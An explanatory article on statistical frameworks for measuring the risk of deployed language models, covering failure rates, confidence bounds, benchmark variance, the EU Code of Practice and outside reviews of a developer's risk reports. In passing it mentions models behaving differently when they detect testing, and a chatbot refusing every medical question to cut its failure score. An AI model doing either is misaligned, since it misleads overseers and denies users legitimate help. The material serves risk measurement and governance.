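# Mathematical frameworks for measuring the risk of deployed language models

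## What a risk metric for a language model is

A risk metric for a language model is a defined quantity that represents how likely or how severe harm from the model is, together with a procedure for estimating it. A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer piece by piece. Companies use these models to answer customers, write software and operate other programs. Developers train the models, deployers build products on them, and regulators oversee both. All three want numbers for how risky a model is in use.

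The mathematics used to measure a language model's risk comes from older fields. Statisticians estimate how often a product fails and how far off that estimate may be. Insurers price events rarer than any in their records, banks summarise what they might lose, and control engineers compute how close a machine is to a dangerous condition. Much of the difficulty in applying these methods to language models arises because they were developed for other purposes.

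### Risk as scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two competing definitions of risk from international standards. ISO 31000, which covers any activity of any organisation, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to the safety definition for advanced AI. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a research agenda from an international conference, likewise focuses risk assessment on severity and likelihood.

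An analyst can't tell from either wording what to write down. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, two risk analysts from the nuclear industry, defined risk by the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each answer to the first question is a scenario s, with a likelihood p and a consequence x. The risk is the set of all these triplets, {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …}. Since nobody can list every scenario, they allowed a last entry for any the analyst had missed.

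An online pharmacy might use a customer-service chatbot to track parcels and arrange refunds. In one scenario, a customer asks the chatbot whether she can take two cold remedies together. It says yes, but both remedies contain paracetamol, and she takes enough to damage her liver. The likelihood of this scenario might be once in ten years of operation, and its consequence is a serious injury. In another scenario, the chatbot sends a customer to the doctor over a harmless rash, which might happen every week and take up an afternoon each time.

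The expected loss is the sum of each scenario's probability p multiplied by its harm x. Kaplan and Garrick objected to calling this number the risk, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same expected loss. They preferred a curve that shows the probability of harm at least as large as each possible size. Any single-number metric keeps only part of the information in that curve.

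### From a query to a decision

Most risk metrics in use are produced in the same way. The analyst first chooses a query distribution, which is the mix of inputs the metric covers and how often each occurs. A tester samples queries from it and collects the system's output for each. A harm judge, which may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model, then labels each output harmful or not. Where harms differ in size, each output also gets a loss, a number that grows with the harm it does. A formula combines the labels or losses into a summary number, which somebody uses to decide whether to release the system, restrict it or take it down.

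The simplest summary number is the failure rate, which is the probability that the output to a query drawn from the query distribution is harmful. For the pharmacy, it might be calculated as follows (the figures are invented).

| Kind of query | Share of queries | Harmful answers within that kind | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels and refunds | 90% | none | 0 |
| Product questions | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 9 per million |
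| Doses, symptoms, combining medicines | 1% | 1 in 500 | 20 per million |
| All queries | 100% | | 29 per million |

If a flu outbreak raises medical questions from 1% to 2% of traffic, and parcel questions fall by one percentage point, the failure rate rises to 49 per million even though the model hasn't changed. A failure rate is therefore a property of a system and a query distribution together. Song and colleagues use "system" to mean one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. If the pharmacy adds a filter that intercepts questions about doses, the failure rate falls without any change to the model.

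The choice of harm judge also affects the measurement. A pharmacist reading transcripts would catch the harmful answer about paracetamol, but might read only 200 conversations in a day. A second language model could read all of them but would make some mistakes. Those mistakes are one of several reasons the measured rate of harm can differ from the rate customers experience.

Assigning a loss to each failure accounts for severity, which the failure rate does not measure. Suppose the pharmacy assigns a loss of 1 to advice that is wrong but does little damage and 1,000 to advice that could kill. If all 29 failures in a million queries are minor, the expected loss is 29 per million queries. If one of the 29 is potentially fatal, the expected loss rises to 1,028 per million queries, though the failure rate is the same. The pharmacy has to choose these loss values by judgment, because no experiment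 can determine them.

### Metric, estimate, threshold

In practice, nobody knows the true failure rate. A tester can only estimate it and compare the estimate with a chosen threshold. For example, US law caps the kilowatt-hours that a refrigerator of a given capacity may use in a year, a case that *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) mentions in passing. Yearly consumption is the metric, the laboratory test result is the estimate, and the legal cap is the threshold. For AI, some of these parts often appear without the others. The same paper cites New York City's law on AI in hiring, which requires an outside audit for bias but sets no level that an employer has to meet.

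In the process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses likelihoods and consequences. This order is sensible because a company that sets its limit after seeing the result can always choose one that the result falls within.

### Ideas borrowed from statistics and engineering

**Random sampling of outputs.** At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question asked twice can therefore get two different answers. For one fixed query, the elicitation probability is the probability that the query produces a given harmful behaviour when someone samples the model. If D(q) is the share of traffic made up by query q, and e(q) is the probability that q gets a harmful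 answer, the failure rate is the weighted average

failure rate = Σ D(q) × e(q), summed over all queries q.

An average failure rate does not show how failures are distributed across questions. A rate of 1 in 500 on medical questions can mean that the model fails on each question once in 500 tries, or that it fails on one question in 500 every time. In the second case, a customer who finds the bad wording can reproduce the failure at will or pass it on. Testers who ask each question only once cannot tell the two cases apart. When a metric is partly random, Piorkowski and colleagues advise measuring it several times and reporting the average and the spread, so that chance variation is not mistaken for a real change.

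**Confidence bound.** Suppose the pharmacy tests its chatbot on 10,000 queries from real traffic. If the true failure rate is 29 per million, the chance of seeing no failures is about 75%, so the most likely estimate is zero, which is too low. A confidence bound is a limit computed from data by a procedure that is wrong at most a stated percentage of the time. For zero failures in 10,000 queries, the usual 95% upper bound is about 300 per million, because at that true rate a test of this size would find no failures only about 5% of the time. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over many uses, although people often misread it as the probability that this chatbot's rate is below 300 per million.

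If the pharmacy's threshold is 50 per million, the model passes on the estimate of zero but fails on the bound of 300. The testers would need about 60,000 answers without a failure to bring the bound down to 50.

A test supports conclusions about next month only if next month's queries resemble the test queries. **Exchangeability** makes this precise by assuming that test cases and later cases could swap places in order without changing their joint distribution. The assumption is weaker than statistical independence, but it still lets us calculate some probabilities without knowing the shape of the distribution. If 999 test conversations and one future conversation are exchangeable, the future one is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 by loss (breaking ties at random), so it has a one in 1,000 chance of being the worst. The flu outbreak and an update to the model both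 violate the assumption. They are examples of drift, a change over time in the inputs a model receives or in how it responds.

An **embedding** is a vector, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers, that represents a text. It is computed so that texts with similar meanings tend to be close together. "Can I take two of these?" and "Is a double dose all right?" share almost no words, but a good embedding method places them near each other. Distances between embeddings can therefore be used to check whether this week's questions have shifted from last month's, or whether an answer resembles known bad ones.

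In engineering, the **state** of a system is whatever one has to know about it now to predict how it will respond to the next input. For a heated room, the temperature may be enough. For the pharmacy's chatbot, the state includes the conversation so far and the customer records the software has opened. If a customer mentions a liver condition in her first message, an answer about paracetamol that would be harmless to someone else is dangerous as a reply to her fifth. A metric that scores each question and answer separately cannot detect this danger, which is the main reason the subject draws on control theory.

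### The arithmetic of scale

Even a very low failure rate can matter when a system answers enough queries. If a model fails on one query in a million and answers a million queries a day, the expected number of failures per day is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. If the failures are independent, the chance of a day without one is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Over a week, that chance rises to about 99.9%.

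To keep the chance of any failure in a year below 5% at that volume, the failure rate would have to be below about one in seven billion queries, which is too low for any team to confirm by asking questions and counting bad answers.

The independence assumption may not hold. Suppose failures arrive in bursts of 100, because a harmful wording spreads on social media and a hundred people try it at once. At the same failure rate, the expected count is still one a day, but about 99 days in 100 have no failures and the remaining day has a hundred. An operator watching the daily record could see no failures for months and believe the system was safe.

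The pharmacy's model receives 20,000 queries a day and fails on 29 per million, so it gives about 212 harmful answers a year. Most of these hurt nobody, because the customer doubts the answer or reads the leaflet in the box. The earlier guess of one liver injury in ten years implies that about one in 2,100 harmful answers causes such an injury. The failure rate neither supports nor contradicts that figure, which has to come from evidence about customers.

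### How one developer reports its gravest risks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes long assessments of whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and it states its conclusions in words. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as "low", and rates severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". Four lines of argument support the second claim, two ending in "unlikely" and two in "somewhat unlikely". Together they may justify "very unlikely", but that depends on how much they rest on the same evidence, and readers cannot check the combined estimate unless each phrase stands for a stated range of probability.

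Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the chance of a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing cybersecurity incidents that involved its models. The estimate rose, but the labels don't show whether it rose by a factor of two or of a hundred.

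Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August risk rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess in October was that this was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed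 or redacted the review but did neither.

The reason behind the agreement matters more than the agreement. A "low" rating based on limited capabilities stops being valid when a more capable model arrives, while one based on good safeguards might stay valid for several models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more broadly that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR, though the essay gives a personal view.

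Piorkowski and colleagues note that a qualitative review tends to be broader and can find problems that a fixed set of tests would miss. A count is also of little use if it is done poorly. Anthropic's February report included a staff survey among its evidence that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as a "no". METR still accepted the "very low" rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

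Automated research is also where Anthropic comes closest to a numerical threshold. The company would start to worry at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", according to SiliconANGLE, which reports that Anthropic believed it had not reached that level. There is no agreed unit for the pace of research, however. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to extensive non-public data, concluded in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

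## What makes a metric fit for governance

A risk metric is fit for governance if people can base a decision on it and defend that decision to someone who doubts it. The requirements depend on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an absolute level of risk to compare with a limit, and underestimating that risk is the most harmful error. A buyer comparing two models needs only the difference between them, so an overly strict harm judge matters little if it is equally strict with both. A metric that triggers a safeguard, such as switching off the pharmacy chatbot's answers about doses, must be available within hours and raise few false alarms. A regulator wants a figure that its own staff could reproduce. An insurer pricing the pharmacy's liability needs to know how often claims will arrive and how much the largest could cost.

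A metric that is useful for one of these decisions may be useless for another. Many AI developers report marginal risk, the difference in risk from some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model, and they warn that absolute risk can then rise undetected. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, a model's tenth successor could carry about 2.6 times its risk, even though every comparison between releases was acceptable.

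### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are risks specific to such models and large enough to affect the EU market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

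Under the Code, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so signatories do not have to put a number on risk. The Code's examples range from the word "moderate" to a percentage interval combined with an interval of damage in euros.

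The rules for risk tiers are stricter. A tier is a level of risk that a company defines in advance, along with the safeguards it would need if a model reached that level. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Companies must define tiers by the model's capabilities, and may also use its tendencies, risk estimates or other metrics. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A company could therefore comply by defining a tier with a test score and describing the risk as "moderate".

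Signatories must also apply a safety margin, which the Code uses to mean an allowance for error. The margin must reflect possible capability gains after the assessment, tests that missed some of the model's abilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that users might get around. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. If a tier starts at 60% of hacking tasks solved and the margin is 15 points, the company must act at 45%, and anyone can check whether it did. If a company instead rates its risk "moderate", there is no number to subtract the margin from, so an outsider can't tell whether the company applied one.

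A signatory to the Code may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it sends the EU's AI Office a justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which it would fail. The Code is stricter about the tests behind that judgment than about the final statement of risk, which can be a single adjective. Its glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires internal validity (accurate results within the test setting), external validity (results that can stand in for behaviour outside it) and reproducibility. Large enough samples, statistical power and repeated runs under varied conditions count as evidence of internal validity.

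### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the property it is named for. An evaluator can test it by scoring systems whose differences are already known. The metric passes if it gives different scores to systems that differ in that property and equal scores to systems that differ only in other ways.

Song and colleagues say the main faults of current AI metrology (the science of measuring AI systems) include weak validity and a lack of standardisation, repeatability and precision. Abstract concepts such as deception and power-seeking are especially hard to measure accurately. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, may also measure a model's skill at taking tests.

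A metric can fail because the answer keys used to compute it are wrong. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes tests of 14 models as agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by operating other software. One metric compared an agent's stated confidence with how often it succeeded. Some answer keys in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, were wrong, so an agent that confidently solved a task could be marked wrong and look overconfident. When the researchers removed the known grading errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

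The AI Act itself relies on a metric with doubtful construct validity. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a count that anyone with the training records can compute easily and repeatedly. The Code's chairs drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers at the frontier. In a 2025 statement, included in the Future of Life Institute's copy, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, so it might soon no longer separate the most advanced models from the rest.

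### Repeatability

A metric is repeatable if a second team, following the same written procedure on the same system, gets the same result within the stated uncertainty. Replacing the prompt or harm judge with an equivalent one also shouldn't reverse a decision based on the metric. Evaluators often just run one configuration several times and report how well the runs agree, which is a much weaker test.

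Simulated data from *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriate language learners' replies are, show the problem with that shortcut. The data cover three models and four prompts, with five runs of each combination. Agreement between runs was between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect, which by convention is highly reliable. Yet the average rating ranged from 2.41 to 2.97 depending on the model, and from 2.47 to 3.04 depending on the prompt. The largest source of error was that the models disagreed about which replies were better. A harm judge could have the same defect, flagging the same outputs on every run while another judge flags different ones.

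*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) offers a way to measure the uncertainty added by using a language model to label items. It starts with the variance from sampling alone, p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of items with the label and n is the number of items. It then adds the variance from repeating the run, changing the design of the labelling task and switching the model. The design effect is this total divided by the sampling variance. Suppose a model labels 10% of 3,000 answers harmful. Sampling alone gives a 95% interval of about ±1.1 percentage points. A design effect of 9 (an invented figure) would widen it to about ±3.2 points, because the width grows with the square root of the variance.

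The behavior of the system under test can vary too. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times and found that the same agent often produced different outcomes under identical conditions. Across models released from early 2024 to late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but their combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally. Those models are now old, but the finding is a good reason to measure reliability directly instead of inferring it from higher accuracy.

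### Stated uncertainty and NIST AI 800-3

A result meets this criterion if it comes with an interval and a statement of the population the interval covers. Evaluators often leave out the population, but the same data can support quite different intervals for different populations.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

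Standard sampling theory shows why the two need different intervals. Suppose a benchmark has n questions and the tester asks each one k times. Let W be the average variance of the answers to a single question, and B the variance in the chance of success from one question to another. If the questions are a random sample from the wider population, the variance of the measured average is

- for benchmark accuracy: W / (n × k)
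- for generalized accuracy: (B + W / k) / n

Asking the same questions more often reduces only the part that contains W, so reducing the part that contains B takes new questions. If a model always answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and the other 40 incorrectly, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. But its generalized accuracy is 80% give or take about 5.5 percentage points, however many times the tester repeats the test.

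Evaluators commonly calculate intervals using the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the work, these intervals are needlessly wide for benchmark accuracy. They are valid for generalized accuracy, but more trials per question can narrow them.

NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which are well established in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the chance p that a language model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

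log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

The analyst assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, then fits the curve and the models' abilities together, using all the answers. A model with ability 2 gets a question of average difficulty (d = 0) right 88% of the time and a question of difficulty 2 right half the time. Averaging the probability of a correct answer, p, over the whole curve gives the model's generalized accuracy.

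NIST applied generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the GLMMs gave estimates of generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions, that were close to those from simpler methods but had narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, which analysts can partly check against the data. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who uses a leaderboard to choose between them could be paying for a difference that applies only to the benchmark's questions.

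Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models. The fitted difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. Either people and language models find different questions hard, or the labels are wrong. A regulator who sets a tier at "expert-level questions" would need to know which explanation is correct.

GLMMs can also separate failures that recur on the same questions from failures that occur on only some attempts, which an average combines. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. Models were more likely to get the same argument question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, while results on the table task varied more between questions. A deployer can find and block questions that a model always gets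 wrong, but can't do this for intermittent failures.

GLMMs need plenty of data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applied related methods to leaderboards for agents and found that on several benchmarks the 95% interval for the variance between models included zero, so the data were consistent with no real difference between the models. It recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods, which convey the uncertainty better, unless the data are dense enough for GLMMs that report a single best estimate. Even with more data, generalized accuracy covers only questions like the ones that benchmark writers chose, and the pharmacy's customers may ask something else.

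### A link to harm

The user of a metric should be able to say how doubling it would affect people. If one in 2,100 of the pharmacy's harmful answers causes a liver injury, doubling the failure rate means an injury every five years instead of every ten. The one-in-2,100 estimate may be poor, but critics can challenge it because it is stated explicitly.

Older industries define their limits in terms of harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For a nuclear plant in the UK, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do and often leave out who might misuse it and what defences they would face. A model that solves twice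 as many hacking tasks may therefore cause twice as many break-ins, ten times as many, or no more than before.

Accuracy scores, like failure rates, don't show how severe a failure is. The Princeton researchers contrast an agent that returns a result in the wrong format with one that deletes a company's live database. They want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average.

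### Behaviour when systems are combined

Products often contain several models and filters, so a useful metric should let an analyst calculate the risk of the whole from its parts, or at least put a limit on it. Expected numbers of failures meet this requirement because they can be added, but there is no such rule for combining ratings such as "low". If the pharmacy's chatbot is expected to produce 212 harmful answers a year and a separate telephone assistant is expected to produce 100, the expected total is 312, even if they tend to fail on the same days.

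A filter's effect on a model's risk is hard to calculate from separate tests of the two. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one query in 1,000, and a filter missed 1% of the harmful texts in a standard test. Multiplying the two rates gives one harmful answer in 100,000 queries. But if the model's harmful answers are the kind the filter misses, the rate stays at one in 1,000. Finding the actual rate requires testing the model and filter together. Song and colleagues note that the insurance methods behind most quantitative risk assessment can fail to capture interactions between risks. Financial mathematicians have written formal axioms for combining losses, known as coherence.

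### Checkability against later events

Before a release, an analyst should be able to write down an observation that would show the estimate is wrong. At 20,000 queries a day, the pharmacy's upper bound of 300 harmful answers per million queries implies an average of at most six a day. If staff review a random sample of conversations and the results suggest 20 a day, then the test missed something or conditions have changed. Banks routinely make this kind of comparison, called backtesting.

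The European Commission's Code requires safety margins to reflect, among other things, the accuracy of past estimates, so a developer whose earlier estimates proved too low should apply a larger margin next time. Signatories must also report serious incidents and include any related patterns they have found, such as data on near misses. For a death, they must report within ten days of learning of their model's involvement. Public incident databases are a weaker check because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, many depend on voluntary reports and may contain the events that drew the most attention.

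Nobody can check an estimate of one catastrophe in a million years this way. An analyst can check only its components, such as the share of attacks that a filter stops.

### Resistance to optimisation

Once a release date depends on a metric, a company has a reason to improve its score in whatever way is easiest. One test compares a system's score on items its developer has seen with its score on fresh items from the same source. A gap larger than the stated uncertainty is a failure. In July 2026, NIST launched an evaluation programme that uses test data developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, hiding the data is meant to keep test items from getting into training data and inflating the scores.

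Keeping test questions secret prevents memorisation, but a score can still improve without a fall in harm. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The pharmacy could also cut its failure rate to almost zero by having the chatbot refuse every medical question. Some customers would then take the two cold remedies without asking anybody, yet the score would improve. An evaluator should therefore look for the easiest way to improve the score and check whether it would also reduce harm.

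### Access for an outside auditor

A metric passes if its owner can state the minimum access an outside auditor would need to recompute it, and the auditor gets that access. To recompute the pharmacy's failure rate, an auditor needs permission to query the system and a representative sample of customer traffic. Sharing that traffic raises privacy problems. Other metrics require access to the model's internal computations. Ziosi and colleagues report evidence that audits restricted to a model's outputs detect too little risk, although developers worry that deeper access could expose their secrets. Song and colleagues favour infrastructure that hides the model's parameters from the evaluator and the exact tests from the developer.

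The Code gives independent evaluators access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with any written reasoning the models produce. A developer can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The AI Office also receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a harm judge mislabels one output in ten, five samples contain no mistake 59% of the time. The Office can ask for more samples, and would need to in order to detect such errors reliably.

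An auditor's access is of little use if the developer controls the result. Ziosi and colleagues describe "external" audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto publication.

### Cost

A metric has to be practical to measure each time the decision comes up. A pharmacist checking 200 conversations a day would take 300 working days to check the 60,000 answers that the pharmacy needs for its threshold of 50 per million. Under the Code, providers generally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, so a check that slow would be out of date before it was finished. The Code also allows lighter automated tests between full assessments.

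The resources a metric requires also limit who can measure it. Ziosi and colleagues note that only a handful of organisations have the expertise and computing power for rigorous outside evaluation.

### The dispute over scoring risk too early

Some researchers worry that regulators will settle on numbers before the science can support them. Ziosi and colleagues accept that risk scores are easy to compare and add up, but warn that the scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are, particularly when used to compare risks in different fields or to divide a budget. Loss of control has no relevant historical record, discrimination is difficult to estimate clearly, and a single named risk may cover a whole family of interacting scenarios. They recommend formats that keep these problems visible and avoid "premature closure around simplified risk scores".

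Ziosi and colleagues concede that when a threshold isn't tied to a concrete scenario of harm, a company can't easily justify its safeguards or judge how strong they should be. They review several proposals for quantitative risk tiers that would tie thresholds to such scenarios. The Princeton researchers point to aircraft systems, which must meet reliability targets matched to the consequences of failure before they enter service. Song and colleagues argue that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins, which gives developers a reason to want it too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the successor to their report, warns that AI capabilities and deployment are growing faster than the ability to measure risk. Its priorities include practical thresholds for unacceptable biological and chemical risk.

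The warning applies much more to a lone score than to numbers in general. When an estimate of "between 1% and 20% a year" is published with the scenarios and evidence behind it, readers can see how vague it is, whereas a rating of "moderate" may be just as vague without showing it. The remaining danger is that people will misuse the range, for instance when a board takes the midpoint and ranks it beside a measured risk. Estimates based on expert judgment also face further objections. A reasonable rule would be to require measured figures with intervals wherever testers can obtain them, and to accept only ranges with stated reasons for everything else.

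### A checklist

Applied to the pharmacy's test of 10,000 queries with no failures, the nine criteria give mixed results.

| Criterion | A metric passes if | The pharmacy's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | it responds to the named property and to nothing else | Unknown until a pharmacist checks the harm judge's labels |
| Repeatability | a second team, or an equivalent prompt or judge, gives the same result within the stated uncertainty | Unknown until a second judge labels the same answers |
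| Stated uncertainty | it has an interval and a named population | Pass: at most 300 per million, for traffic like the test queries |
| Link to harm | its user can say how harm changes when it doubles | Weak: the injury ratio is a guess |
| Combination | the risk of the whole follows from the parts, or has a limit | Pass for separate channels; a new filter needs a joint test |
| Later events | a future record could contradict it | Pass: an average above six harmful answers a day would |
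| Resistance to optimisation | the score holds on fresh items, and the cheapest way to improve it also reduces harm | Fail: refusing all medical questions improves it |
| Auditor access | an outsider has the access needed to recompute it | Pass if the auditor gets query access and a traffic sample |
| Cost | its owner can afford to repeat it whenever the decision recurs | Pass with a model as judge; a pharmacist would need 50 working days |

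## Failure rates with confidence bounds

The pharmacy's upper bound of 300 harmful answers per million queries comes from a method that the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The method requires only answers from the model, and many newer certificates for language models use it at some step.

### From a count of failures to a bound

Suppose a tester draws n queries independently from the query distribution, samples one output for each, and counts x outputs that the harm judge labels harmful. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate compatible with a count as low as x.

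Let p be the true failure rate. The probability of exactly k failures in n tests is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of n. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) = α, summed over k from 0 to x,

where α is the error rate the tester accepts, usually 5%. At any failure rate above the bound, a count of x or lower would have a probability below α. The lower bound solves the same equation with the sum running from x to n. A tester who wants both ends gives half of α to each.

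With no failures, the sum has a single term, (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to α gives the bound 1 − α^(1/n). For α = 0.05 this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% for its upper end, so its upper bound is about 3.7/n.

| Failures in 10,000 tests | Measured rate, per million | 95% upper bound (one-sided), per million |
|---|---|---|
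| 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 100 | 470 |
| 2 | 200 | 630 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,700 |

A system whose failure rate is below the threshold can still fail a test that allows no failures. The pharmacy chatbot's true rate is 29 per million, well under its threshold of 50, but it has only about an 18% chance of giving 60,000 answers in a row without a failure. With about 580,000 answers, the tester can allow up to 20 failures and still keep the upper bound within 50 per million, which raises the chatbot's chance of passing to about 80%. The tester has to choose the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the count looks good invalidates the 5% guarantee.

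The bound, like the failure rate, applies only to the query distribution, system version and harm judge used in the test, so the judge's mistakes affect both. The bound also assumes that the queries are drawn independently. Suppose the 10,000 queries are 100 questions reworded 100 times each, and all the rewordings of a question succeed or fail together. The sample size is then effectively 100, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. If the tester sends one fixed query n times, the same formula bounds only that query's elicitation probability.

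### The limits of testing

Suppose a provider answers a billion queries a day and has run 10,000 tests without a failure. Its upper bound of 3 in 10,000 allows up to 300,000 failures a day. A bound of one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure and would still allow up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but the tests can't rule these figures out.

By the same rule, a tester who wants to show that failures happen less than once in some period needs about three periods' worth of traffic without a failure. To show a rate below one failure a year, the pharmacy would need 22 million failure-free answers, and the provider with a billion queries a day would need about 1.1 trillion.

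Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software at that limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. A tester would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Flight software handles about ten inputs a second, so its failure rate per input has to be below 3 in 10^15.

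They found one exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Language models partly fit this description, since a developer can run many copies in parallel and ask questions faster than a small deployer's customers do. This helps the pharmacy much more than the provider with a billion queries a day, whose traffic already uses an enormous amount of computing power.

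Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with data. If the observer begins with no opinion and sees a program run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t + t₀).

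After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. For an observer to give even odds of a million clean hours after testing for only 1,000, they must have given nearly those odds before testing began.

That belief would need its own evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers had enough. Suppose a development method has produced ten products that all met the target. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that the eleventh also meets it is 11/12, which is far too low for a safety-critical system. Engineers in other fields can test a part under more stress than it will face in use, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Software has no such continuity, so a chatbot that handles a difficult question about medicines may still fail on an easy one.

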